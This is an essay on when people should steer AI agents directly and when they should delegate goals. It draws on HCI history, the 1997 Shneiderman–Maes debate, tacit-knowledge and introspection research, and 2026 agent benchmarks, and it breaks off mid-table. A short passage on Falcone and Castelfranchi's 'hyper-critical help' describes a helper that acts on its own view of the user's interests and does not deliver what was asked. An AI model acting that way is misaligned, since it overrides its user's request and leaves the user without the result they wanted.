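# When Users Should Steer Directly Rather Than Delegate Goals to AI Agents

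## What is the difference between steering a system and giving it a goal?

People using a computer system can steer it, determining the result step by step by hand or through software controls, or they can delegate, giving it a goal and letting it choose the steps. Someone who drags a paragraph to a new place in a document is steering, while someone who asks an AI agent (a program that plans and acts on a user's behalf) to make the document easier to read is delegating. Researchers in human-computer interaction have compared the two since the 1980s. In 1997, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman expressed doubt in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that vague statements of goals usually work. The choice matters most when people want something they would recognise but cannot fully describe.

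Suppose someone wants twelve photographs arranged on the living-room wall so that they look right. The wall has a light switch in an awkward place. The person would hate to see their grandmother's portrait in a bottom corner, but hasn't thought to say so. A system can look at the wall, work out a layout and get the frames up, either with a robot or by hiring a handyman. The person has five ways to convey what they want.

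The person can state the goal: "Hang these so that they look right." This takes a few seconds and leaves nearly everything to the system. Even if the frames were all one size and the person asked for three rows of four, the request would still allow all 479,001,600 ways of arranging the photographs. This problem is called underspecification, which means that many results fit the request but the person would accept only some of them.

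A person can give a demonstration by arranging the pictures on the hallway wall themselves and asking the system to make the living room match. The system then has a result the person accepted, but it must work out which features mattered. The person may have cared about the equal gaps or about having the oldest pictures on the left, and they may have used two rows only because the hallway ceiling is low.

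A user can sketch the layout by hand. The sketch settles roughly where things go, but the system has to decide how literally to take it. A crooked row of boxes might mean that the user's hand shook or that they want a looser arrangement. If the boxes are blank, the system also chooses which photograph goes in each.

Users can move the frames themselves, either on the wall or on an image of the wall. The system then makes no layout decisions and at most drills the holes. This takes the user an afternoon, and they have to work out what is wrong whenever the wall looks wrong.

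Users can also answer the system's questions, such as which of two layouts they prefer or whether the family pictures should hang together. Researchers call this preference elicitation. The system decides what to ask, when to stop, and what to do about everything it didn't ask. If no question covers the grandmother's picture, the system may still put it in the corner.

### Direct manipulation, delegation and fidelity

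Dragging frames around on a picture of the wall is direct manipulation. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), drew the idea from systems with unusually enthusiastic users, including full-page text editors, an early spreadsheet and video games. In these systems the object of interest stays visible, and the user acts on it physically instead of typing complicated commands. Each step is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is immediately visible. Shneiderman's favourite example was driving, where the driver turns the wheel, sees the view shift and corrects. With typed commands, the driver would have to enter LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to check the car's direction.

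By this standard, hanging picture frames on nails is steering but not quite direct manipulation, because the holes stay in the plaster. People can keep their early choices reversible by first taping up paper cut to the size of the frames.

However, *Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter on interface design, notes that neither Shneiderman's article nor the other key publications defined the "object of interest". On the wall, it could be a frame, the gap between two frames or the whole arrangement. If the software only lets people drag frames, someone who cares about even spacing has to adjust the gaps by moving frames, and each gap they correct upsets the next one.

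*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines a delegated task as a pair of an action and the state of the world that it should produce. Delegating either one therefore means delegating the other too, though someone who delegates a result may know nothing about the action needed to produce it. In close delegation, the delegator specifies everything and the other party only executes it, for example by putting a nail 150 centimetres up the wall and 40 from the corner. In open delegation, the delegator gives only a result or an abstract action. Giving an AI agent a goal is open delegation. People may delegate this way out of laziness, but they also often lack local knowledge that the task needs, such as where the pipes run behind the plaster.

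Delegation also transfers authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up a task because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) ask developers to write down what a system may take over, with how much authority and oversight, and how control comes back. They object that current practice buries these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. The instruction "Make it look right" doesn't specify whether the system may drill into the wall, spend money or throw out a cracked frame.

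The natural measure for comparing the five ways is fidelity, or how closely the result matches what the user would accept after inspecting it. The wording of the request is only evidence of what the user would accept. A level, evenly spaced grid with the grandmother in the corner meets the request but has low fidelity. A layout that ignores the request for a grid could have high fidelity if the user likes it better. Steering does not guarantee fidelity either, since someone with a poor eye can spend all day arranging the wall and dislike the result.

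### The gulfs between a person and a machine

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, used mental effort to explain why moving a frame can convey an intention better than a sentence about it. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person intends and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine shows and the person's judgement of whether they got what they wanted. Wider gulfs take more thinking to cross and make the interface feel less direct.

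Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. The user wants to control how fast the level rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the user has to remember earlier readings and compare. Displaying the rate removes that work. An agent's closing message can have the same fault. "All twelve frames are level and six centimetres apart" may be true, but the person still has to look at the frames to judge whether the arrangement looks right.

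How direct an interface is depends on the task. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a piano is more direct than a violin for producing a middle C, because the player just presses a key instead of drawing a bow and finding the exact spot on the string. The violin can be more direct for playing a piece well, because the violinist shapes vibrato and small changes of pitch by touch, while the pianist, as they put it, "throws hammers at strings". The same is true of arranging frames on a wall. A sentence is the most direct way to get twelve frames up by Friday, but it is a clumsy way to get the left side a little looser.

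Hutchins and colleagues also distinguish interfaces built as a conversation, where the user and system exchange descriptions of a world that isn't shown, from interfaces built as a model world, where the user acts on the things themselves. They thought language was better for repetition, precision, and statements about a whole class of things. For example, a grid of pictures with three rows of four has seventeen gaps between neighbouring frames. One sentence can set them all to six centimetres, while a person working by hand has to set them one at a time. A good interface also doesn't help someone who does not understand the task. Even if the interface is so easy to use that the user stops noticing it, they still have to work out how to arrange the pictures.

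In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) start from Donald Norman's seven stages of using a machine: set a goal, form an intention, specify the actions, carry them out, perceive the new state, interpret it, and evaluate it against the goal. They argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since the user no longer has to specify or perform the actions, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because probabilistic output is harder to interpret and check. They add a gulf of envisioning, the difficulty of foreseeing which prompt would produce a good result. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the wall example. When a person delegates, the system takes over the middle stages, but the person still has to know what they want and judge the result.

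Steering also lets a person correct mistakes sooner. Someone moving picture frames checks the result and adjusts every few seconds, and can fix a bad move with one more. Someone who delegates the job may check the result only once, after the holes are in the wall.

### Handing over the goal, the method or the execution

Steering and delegating are the ends of a range, and most work falls between them. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or agent. They wondered which style people would come to prefer. A person can use both within a minute. For example, the person sketches a cluster, the system proposes three versions, and the person drags two frames and tells the system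 to drill. Designers call an interface mixed-initiative when user and system can each act, ask or take over during the task.

These ways also overlap. Shneiderman's 1983 article describes how an operator programs an industrial robot by guiding its "hand" through a spray-painting job. The computer records the movements and repeats them. The operator steers during the first pass. The recording would become a demonstration in the full sense if the system used it to work out how to paint a differently shaped part.

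"Handing over the task" can mean three things. A user may hand over the execution (driving the nails), the method (working out where the nails go) or the goal itself (deciding what would count as looking right). The five ways divide these up differently.

| Way of conveying the wish | What counts as looking right | Where each frame goes | Putting the frames up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | User in part, system for whatever the words leave open | System | System |
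| Demonstrating on another wall | User by example, system infers the rule | System | System |
| Sketching the layout | Mostly user | User roughly, system exactly | System |
| Moving the frames | User | User | User, or system once the layout is final |
| Answering questions | User where asked, system elsewhere | System | System |

The first row is the easiest to misjudge. Someone who says "make it look right" hands over part of the goal while believing they have handed over only the work, because the system must decide what "right" means before it can hang anything. Falcone and Castelfranchi make a similar point about method: anyone who openly delegates an action also delegates the search for a plan, and sometimes the choice between alternatives.

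Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe how far a helper may depart from the request. Literal help does exactly what the delegator asked. "Overhelp" does that and more, such as straightening the pictures in the hallway as well. "Critical help" reaches the requested result by another route. In "hyper-critical help", the helper acts on an interest the delegator had not considered and does not fully deliver what they asked for. For example, it hangs the photographs in the hallway because sunlight in the living room would fade them. Any of these might please the delegator, but Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that the more an agent can solve problems and choose for itself, the more likely the outcome is to differ from what the delegator expected.

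Once the work is done, the delegator can check the result, have the helper or a third party check it, or skip the check. Anyone with a level and a tape measure can check that the frames on a wall are straight, but only the person who wanted them there can check that the wall looks right.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now take over much of the method and execution. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, also from December 2026, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *LifeVal* (2026) introduces the company's benchmark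 for such work, with everyday tasks from finding childcare to government paperwork. The average score on its 169 tasks rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). For longer technical work, the evaluation nonprofit METR published new measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent like this could plausibly measure the wall, order the hooks and send a handyman a drilling plan, but it may not know the fact about the grandmother.

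The models did worse on tasks in METR's update that no program can mark automatically. METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations they designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of that is surely a lack of skill, since designing a good evaluation is hard even for someone who knows exactly what the staff want. But "useful to METR's staff" also depends mainly on the staff's judgement, much as "looks right" depends on the householder's. Tomašev and colleagues treat such subjective tasks separately. They expect a task like "design a compelling logo" to need a person who specifies the values and gives feedback over several rounds, however capable the agent is.

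## Why are some intentions hard to put into words or rules?

Someone who says "I can't explain it, but I'd know it if I saw it" could have any of four problems, and what helps with one may be useless for another.

Users may lack the words for what they want. Suppose the householder with the twelve photographs wants the top of the group to dip in the middle like a slack rope. They can trace the curve in the air with a finger, but they may not know that mathematicians call it a catenary, and the word would still leave open how deep the dip should go. Quantities can be just as hard to state. "A little looser on the left" could mean one extra centimetre between frames or four, and the householder has no number in mind and would adjust the frames until the spacing looked right.

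An intention may also involve too many details to list, even though each is easy to state. Twelve frames have 24 coordinates, and twelve photographs make 66 pairs that could end up side by side. The householder probably cares about only a few of those pairs, such as the two cousins who no longer speak, but would have to think through every one of the 66 to find them all. The grandmother's portrait is the same sort of detail, easy to mention once somebody thinks of it.

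Sometimes people recognise the right result only when they see it. The householder may reject five layouts and accept the sixth at a glance, without knowing what makes it better. They have a standard, but they can apply it only to a layout they can see.

Finally, the intention may not exist yet. Someone who moved in last week may not have decided whether the room should feel formal or cosy, and a bigger vocabulary won't help them describe a preference they don't have. Answering questions or drawing often helps people in this position decide what they want.

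### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge without being able to say how. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it. Even experts rely heavily on tacit knowledge, and Polanyi thought that scientific discovery depended on it too.

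The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished kinds of such knowledge by where they come from, as Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. People gain somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a bicycle upright, by dealing with the physical world, and they carry it in their bodies. They gain collective tacit knowledge by taking part in social life, and the group as a whole holds it. A cyclist uses collective knowledge to tell whether the driver at a junction is about to give way, and has to learn this again after moving to another country. Hanging pictures on the living-room wall uses both kinds. People rely on somatic knowledge when they nudge a frame until it feels level, and on collective knowledge when they recognise that visitors would see putting the grandmother's picture in the bottom corner as a slight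 to her.

Collective knowledge is the harder of the two to turn into rules, because groups keep changing what they expect. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter, which nobody can do by following a fixed recipe. Even where rules exist, people need shared practice to apply them. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

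### How people explain their own choices

People who cannot say why they like something often don't realize it, and give a fluent but wrong answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

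People can also mistake an effect for a cause. In another of the experiments, half the students watched a teacher with a European accent act warmly in an interview, and half watched him act coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and most of them also found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. They insisted that these traits had made them like him less, when in fact his coldness had made them find the traits irritating.

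Nisbett and Wilson argued that people do not observe the causes of their judgements but pick a cause that sounds plausible, much as an onlooker would. They had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same effect. On this account, people explain their judgements correctly when the real cause is also an obvious one.

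The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and people may have been right that something else mattered more. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found that people did have some insight into their own mental processes. It is therefore doubtful that people have no access to their reasons, but hard to dispute that they can be confidently wrong about them.

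The weaker claim is enough to cause trouble for someone instructing an agent. "I like the hallway because the gaps are even" is partly a guess. If the guess is wrong, an agent that follows it will reproduce the even gaps and lose whatever the person actually liked. Watching what people choose doesn't fully solve this either. The stockings were identical, so the choices mostly reflected where each pair lay on the table.

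Giving reasons can also change a preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated the jams. The same thing happened when 243 students chose college courses. But expert opinion is a strange standard for jam, since people aren't wrong to enjoy one that experts dislike.

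In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded this and measured whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, which were a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then privately chose a poster to take home. The Monet or the Van Gogh was chosen by 95% of the women who had not given reasons, compared with 64% of the women who had. When an experimenter phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

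Wilson and colleagues explain this with the example of a Monet painting of a haystack. A person may like the picture, but when they look for reasons, the easiest ones to put into words are that a haystack is a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant. They adopt the opinion those reasons support and choose accordingly. Over the following weeks they go back to their usual way of judging pictures and regret the choice. The experiment was small, and too few people took the humorous posters to establish that the regret was concentrated among them. Still, the result should worry anyone who designs an assistant to ask "What do you like about it?" before the user has chosen. In earlier work by the same group, analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot, which suggests that the danger is greatest for novices.

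Describing something can also interfere with memory. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face from memory became worse at recognising it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 2014 many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment and found the effect again, mainly when people wrote the description just before the recognition test.

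### Measuring what written criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues set out in October 2026 to measure how much a good description leaves out, which these experiments don't measure. They used 317 million existing human judgements of 2.8 million texts from seven domains: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements include editors' and maintainers' decisions to accept a text, prizes and other expert selections, and votes or citations from a whole community. The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from these judgements, such as guessing which stories readers voted for, but could calculate how much a description leaves out for only 28 of them.

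For each task, they compared three ways of predicting the choice. The first uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a software change breaks a test that used to pass. The second adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", and a language model scores each text against them. The third, the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. The difference between the full model and the written criteria is the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that written criteria miss.

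Poor written criteria would make the comparison unfair, so the researchers used four automatic methods to propose criteria from texts and outcomes. On some tasks, they ran further rounds to find criteria that earlier searches had missed. They estimated the value of the criteria still undiscovered with a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If the last round of searching raised the score by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about G × μ / (1 − μ). For example, if the last round added 0.01 and half of its proposals were new, the remaining criteria should add at most about another 0.01. This estimate assumes that the searches tend to find the most useful criteria first.

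The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of preference that writing captures is therefore:

(score with written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the full model − 0.5)

For story votes this is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, which leaves a gap of 43%. The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere.

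| What people chose | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, by readers' votes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Academic papers, by citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Software changes, by maintainers' acceptance | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Mathematics answers, by readers' votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Jokes, by readers' votes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
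| Comments on proposed regulations, by whether the agency responded | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| News articles, by homepage placement | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

The gap was about 39% for both peer review and creative writing, and between 11% and 15% for humour, code, comments on regulations, mathematics and press releases.

The paper's introduction makes humour look harder to explain than its results do. The introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where people can articulate only 61% to 85% of shared preference. This grouping is misleading, though it doesn't strictly contradict the detailed results, where humour's median is 85%, the top of that range, and its gap is about the same size as code's. The published scores for the five humour tasks give shares from 68% to 96%. Programs do badly on humour, capturing a median of only 30%, so apparently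 people can explain a joke quite well but can't write a program that checks whether it is funny.

The evidence for a gap is much stronger for some tasks than for others. On four tasks, including the BBC's most-read articles, undiscovered criteria could close the gap entirely. The full model may also have learned things unrelated to quality, such as how long a text is. Spangher and colleagues tested this severely on thirteen tasks by removing everything in the full model's score that tracked such features. The full model still beat the written criteria on only three, including story votes and citations. They argue that the test removes too much, since a longer story may be a better one. That's a fair point, but the case for a gap is still much weaker for code and mathematics than for stories and citations, where it is strong.

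To see what the written criteria missed, two people read texts that the full model rated highly but that did not score highly on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them any further. The criterion "be original" is easy to write down, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular story is original.

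The gap was smallest for expert selections and largest for community votes, and it tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, though Spangher and colleagues did not test that idea directly. They suggest that experts who must defend their selections favour qualities they can state. The poster experiment raises the less flattering possibility that having to give reasons pushes judges towards whatever is easiest to defend.

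A gap between written criteria and the full model matters when someone uses the criteria to pick a winner. When the two picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For story votes, it was right only 1.5 times as often.

Spangher and colleagues also argue that emphasizing written criteria loses the unwritten part of preference. They had language models write new texts, mixed in some human ones, and ranked each batch twice, once by the written criteria and once by the full model. On average, the full model's top-ranked text was at the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked text was only at the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked text was a scene between master and apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The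 full model's was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. The direction of the result is plausible, but nobody asked human readers which story they preferred or trained a model on the criteria to see whether its writing got worse. Some of the imbalance is also built in, because the full model can take account of the written criteria and other qualities, while the criteria ranking uses only the criteria.

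All of this concerns shared preference, meaning what editors, juries or crowds tend to choose. The study groups individual taste with random noise, so it wouldn't measure the householder's feelings about the grandmother's portrait. One person's wish could be easier to state than a crowd's, since it may depend on a single fact about one photograph, but it could also be harder to learn because there aren't thousands of earlier examples to learn from.

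### Can a model explain what an expert cannot?

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied tutors who help children with mathematics. In an earlier project, researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to write down how the experts think. It produced an eight-step guide.

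In one experiment, GPT-4o's replies to pupils' mistakes scored about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale with the guide from the conversations than with the guide from the interviews. In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies after seeing one of several guides or none. The guide from the conversations brought their scores about half a point closer to the experts' than the guide from the interviews did.

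This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that experts know more than they can tell and that a model can put some of it into words. Most of the improvement was in how caring the replies sounded, and the two guides did not differ significantly in how useful the replies were. The second step in the guide drawn from the conversations is "Acknowledge the Student's Effort". The experts had also mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but their guide lists it as one of about ten possible strategies. So the experts were able to describe encouragement, and the model's guide added how regularly they used it.

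The scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o assigned them, though its marks agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors. Replies written with the guide from the conversations scored higher than the experts' own, so the scale can't be measuring how closely a reply resembles an expert's. General tips from two college teaching websites did about as well overall, though they led to less useful replies. When Cho and colleagues repeated the work with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, its guides did not help.

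### Hard to say or impossible to say

Intentions that seem hard to put into words are often ones that nobody has put into words yet. In Spangher and colleagues' study of a joke contest called #HashtagWars, the first set of written criteria predicted the staff's favourite jokes barely better than chance, with a score of 0.529. Searching further for criteria raised the score to 0.703, close to the full model's 0.732. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that almost none of the staff's taste could be put into words.

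When someone lacks the word for what they want, the problem is usually limited to that person and that moment. A picture framer could describe the dip in the row of photographs, and so could the householder with a tape measure. A long list of details could also be written out, but hardly anyone would bother. When someone can only recognise what they want, another person or a model may be able to put it into words by studying enough examples, though for stories and citations much of it seems to remain unexplained even after a thorough search. If the person hasn't yet formed an intention, no description of it can be true at that moment.

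Some things may also stop working once somebody writes them down. Spangher and colleagues speculate that this is true of some creative writing and humour, where part of the point is for writer and reader to discover that they understand each other without spelling it out. This idea would be hard to test.

Even if the right words exist, the householder may not be able to find them this evening. The full model for story votes learned from tens of thousands of stories, while the householder has only one hallway as an example. If they can't say what is wrong with the left side of the wall, moving two frames themselves may be quicker than continuing to search for the words.

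## What did the 1997 debate over direct manipulation and agents settle?

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman twice debated Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. He thought people should operate software themselves, while she thought they would have to hand many tasks to agents, software that acts for them. Excerpts appear in Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). By the end, both accepted that agents need good direct-manipulation interfaces and that users must be able to understand and control them. They did not settle which approach gets people closer to what they want, because neither presented a test comparing the two approaches on the same task.

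### Shneiderman's case for control

Shneiderman wanted people to understand the display, predict what the system would do and feel in control, so that they would take responsibility for the result. He also thought interfaces wasted human eyesight. A typical screen showed about 40 icons, and he wanted 4,000 or more items in an orderly layout.

His FilmFinder showed films as coloured marks, with the year along the bottom and popularity up the side. Users dragged a slider to remove long films, pressed a button to keep only dramas, or zoomed in on recent hits. The display responded within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. Users could keep narrowing the choice until they saw something they liked, without having to describe the film they wanted.

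Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders from Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken far longer. The researchers first took some yellow lines in the display for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found drug busts in one county, where the young people had all come in on the same day on the same charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a viewer might notice. This is his best argument about hard-to-state intentions, because nobody could have told an agent to look for drug busts without knowing they were there.

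One audience member complained that these demonstrations were beside the point, since Maes would welcome good displays too, and asked for examples of agents doing harm. The complaint was fair, because Shneiderman's evidence against the other side was mostly a list of failed products. Several programs that answered questions typed in ordinary language had left the market, and so had Microsoft Bob, which used cartoon characters as helpers. In his companion paper of the same year, Shneiderman added that people found information faster with his displays than with natural-language queries, and that pilots switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they find too complex to predict. The product failures show only that the language software of the time was poor, not that delegation was a mistake.

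### Maes's case for delegation

Maes used "agent" to mean software that learns a user's interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as those interests change. She argued that people needed such software because computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a file stayed where its owner put it, whereas the web changed constantly and had no structure anyone could draw. Its users had no training, and many couldn't program a video recorder. They also had more and more to keep track of, and overloaded people eventually have to delegate.

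Her other argument is about what people want to spend their time on rather than overload, so no improvement in direct manipulation can answer it. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. She accepted that she would therefore never learn about cars, and preferred to learn about other things.

Her group's agents got their instructions in different ways. Letizia tracked which web pages a person read, picked out common keywords, and followed links from the current page to find similar pages. It might point someone who often read about scuba diving to pages on diving in Florida within a general entertainment site. Firefly tracked people's tastes in entertainment and alerted them to new films without being asked.

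Kasbah, which two hundred people had already tested, bought and sold second-hand goods. In Maes's example, the owner of a U2 album told the agent to ask for $12, go no lower than $9, take up to two months, and hold out on price until near the end. Kasbah is a better example of delegation than Letizia, but it doesn't show that a vague goal is enough. The seller had already turned "get me a good price" into three numbers and a bargaining strategy, much as Shneiderman would have wanted, instead of leaving those decisions to the agent.

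Few of these agents took goals in ordinary language. Maes thought speech was too ambiguous for most uses and suggested using it alongside other input. A user dragging a rectangle, for example, could tell the agent which corner mattered. So the debate was mostly about software that guessed people's interests from their behaviour, rather than software that carried out spoken or written requests.

### How far the two sides moved

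Maes argued for delegation more strongly in her written position for the second debate than she did on stage. In Maes, Shneiderman and Miller's *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), she wrote that for untrained consumers direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two approaches complementary. She said an agent uses an application much as a person does, so the person still needs a good interface to the same application and a way to bypass the agent. She also proposed adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight films the user might like.

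Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting software that adapts to the user, as long as it works out of sight and the interface stays predictable. A car, for example, goes when the driver turns the key and presses the pedal, although the engine is constantly adjusting itself to temperature and fuel mixture. He praised Firefly on these grounds, noting that its website let people make choices by clicking and didn't mention agents.

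When asked what he disliked about agents, he replied that the word limited designers' imagination, led them to neglect the interface, and undermined human responsibility. These objections concern how people design and talk about agents, and Maes accepted much of what he wanted designers to do instead. However, an agent that takes the initiative can't always be as predictable as a car's accelerator, because it isn't much use if it tells users only what they already expect.

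Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed because he designed for professionals working with well-organised data, while she designed for people who used the web for a couple of hours a week. This explains the youth-justice display, but it doesn't explain the difference between FilmFinder and Firefly, which both help ordinary people find a film. That difference depends on whether the person feels like searching. Maes said that people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion, and the same person might want to search one day and not the next.

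She also limited her claim to tasks where mistakes do little harm. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, the user ignores it. She had chosen such tasks because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. When she was asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had been working on something completely different.

### Which premises still hold in 2026

Shneiderman's claim that natural-language interfaces fail is out of date, and he has changed his own proposals accordingly. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, suggests that people start with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with buttons, sliders and checkboxes. He points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so are unlikely to ask for. Visible controls would let people recognise an option instead of having to think of it.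 This would help someone who lacks the word for what they want, but only if the designer has thought to include that option. He offers no test of the design. Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

Shneiderman's doubts about vague requests have held up better. Nielsen argues in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (2026) that most prompts leave out important details and that much of a language model's value comes from filling them in plausibly. Models can now do this well enough that a vague request often produces something useful, which Shneiderman did not expect, but the details they fill in may not be the ones the person wanted.

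His claim about the eye has weakened too. A current agent could probably find the drug busts if someone asked it to look for anything odd in the records, though the user would still have to decide which oddities mattered.

Agents' mistakes can also be more serious now. OpenAI's Dots send email and spend money, and a message to the wrong person is hard to take back. Maes's reason for caution still applies, since agents still make mistakes. Current agents could copy a simple protection from Kasbah, where the seller set a minimum price, so the agent could not sell for less than $9.

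Her argument from overload has become stronger, but her argument about untrained users now supports both sides. Beginners find it much easier to start because almost anyone can type a request, but they may find it harder to learn what else they could ask for, because a blank box doesn't show them the options.

The points on which the two speakers agreed have lasted best. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) announced a workshop on combining agents with direct manipulation, arguing that better algorithms alone cannot fix language models' invented facts, unpredictable output and lack of transparency. This is a position rather than a finding, but it is notable that Henry Lieberman holds it, since he came from Maes's side. He had built Letizia and was in the audience in 1997.

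They never settled who is responsible when an agent gets something wrong. Maes's written position contrasted working with an agent to "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes", which suggests that delegation relieves people of some responsibility. On stage she said that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she didn't see why agents differed from other software. Yet two years earlier she had told WIRED that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something they didn't want, as Rogers recalls in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*

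A small accident at the second debate shows why assigning blame is difficult. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and almost every picture was blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving too little feedback. With an agent that spends money, each of the three would have a reason to blame the other two. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise warns that when a system has high autonomy and people have little control, it becomes unclear who is to blame for errors.

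Shneiderman still says that a computer is just a tool and that only people have intentions. Shah agrees that computers have no agency but thinks "just a tool" understates the problem, because a computer, unlike a hammer, can change what its users think they know and make it unclear who deserves the credit.

### Can automation and control both be high?

In 2020 Shneiderman turned his half-concession into a general theory. Engineers had long ranked systems on a single scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, more automation always means less control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, measures the two separately, which gives four combinations:

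| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
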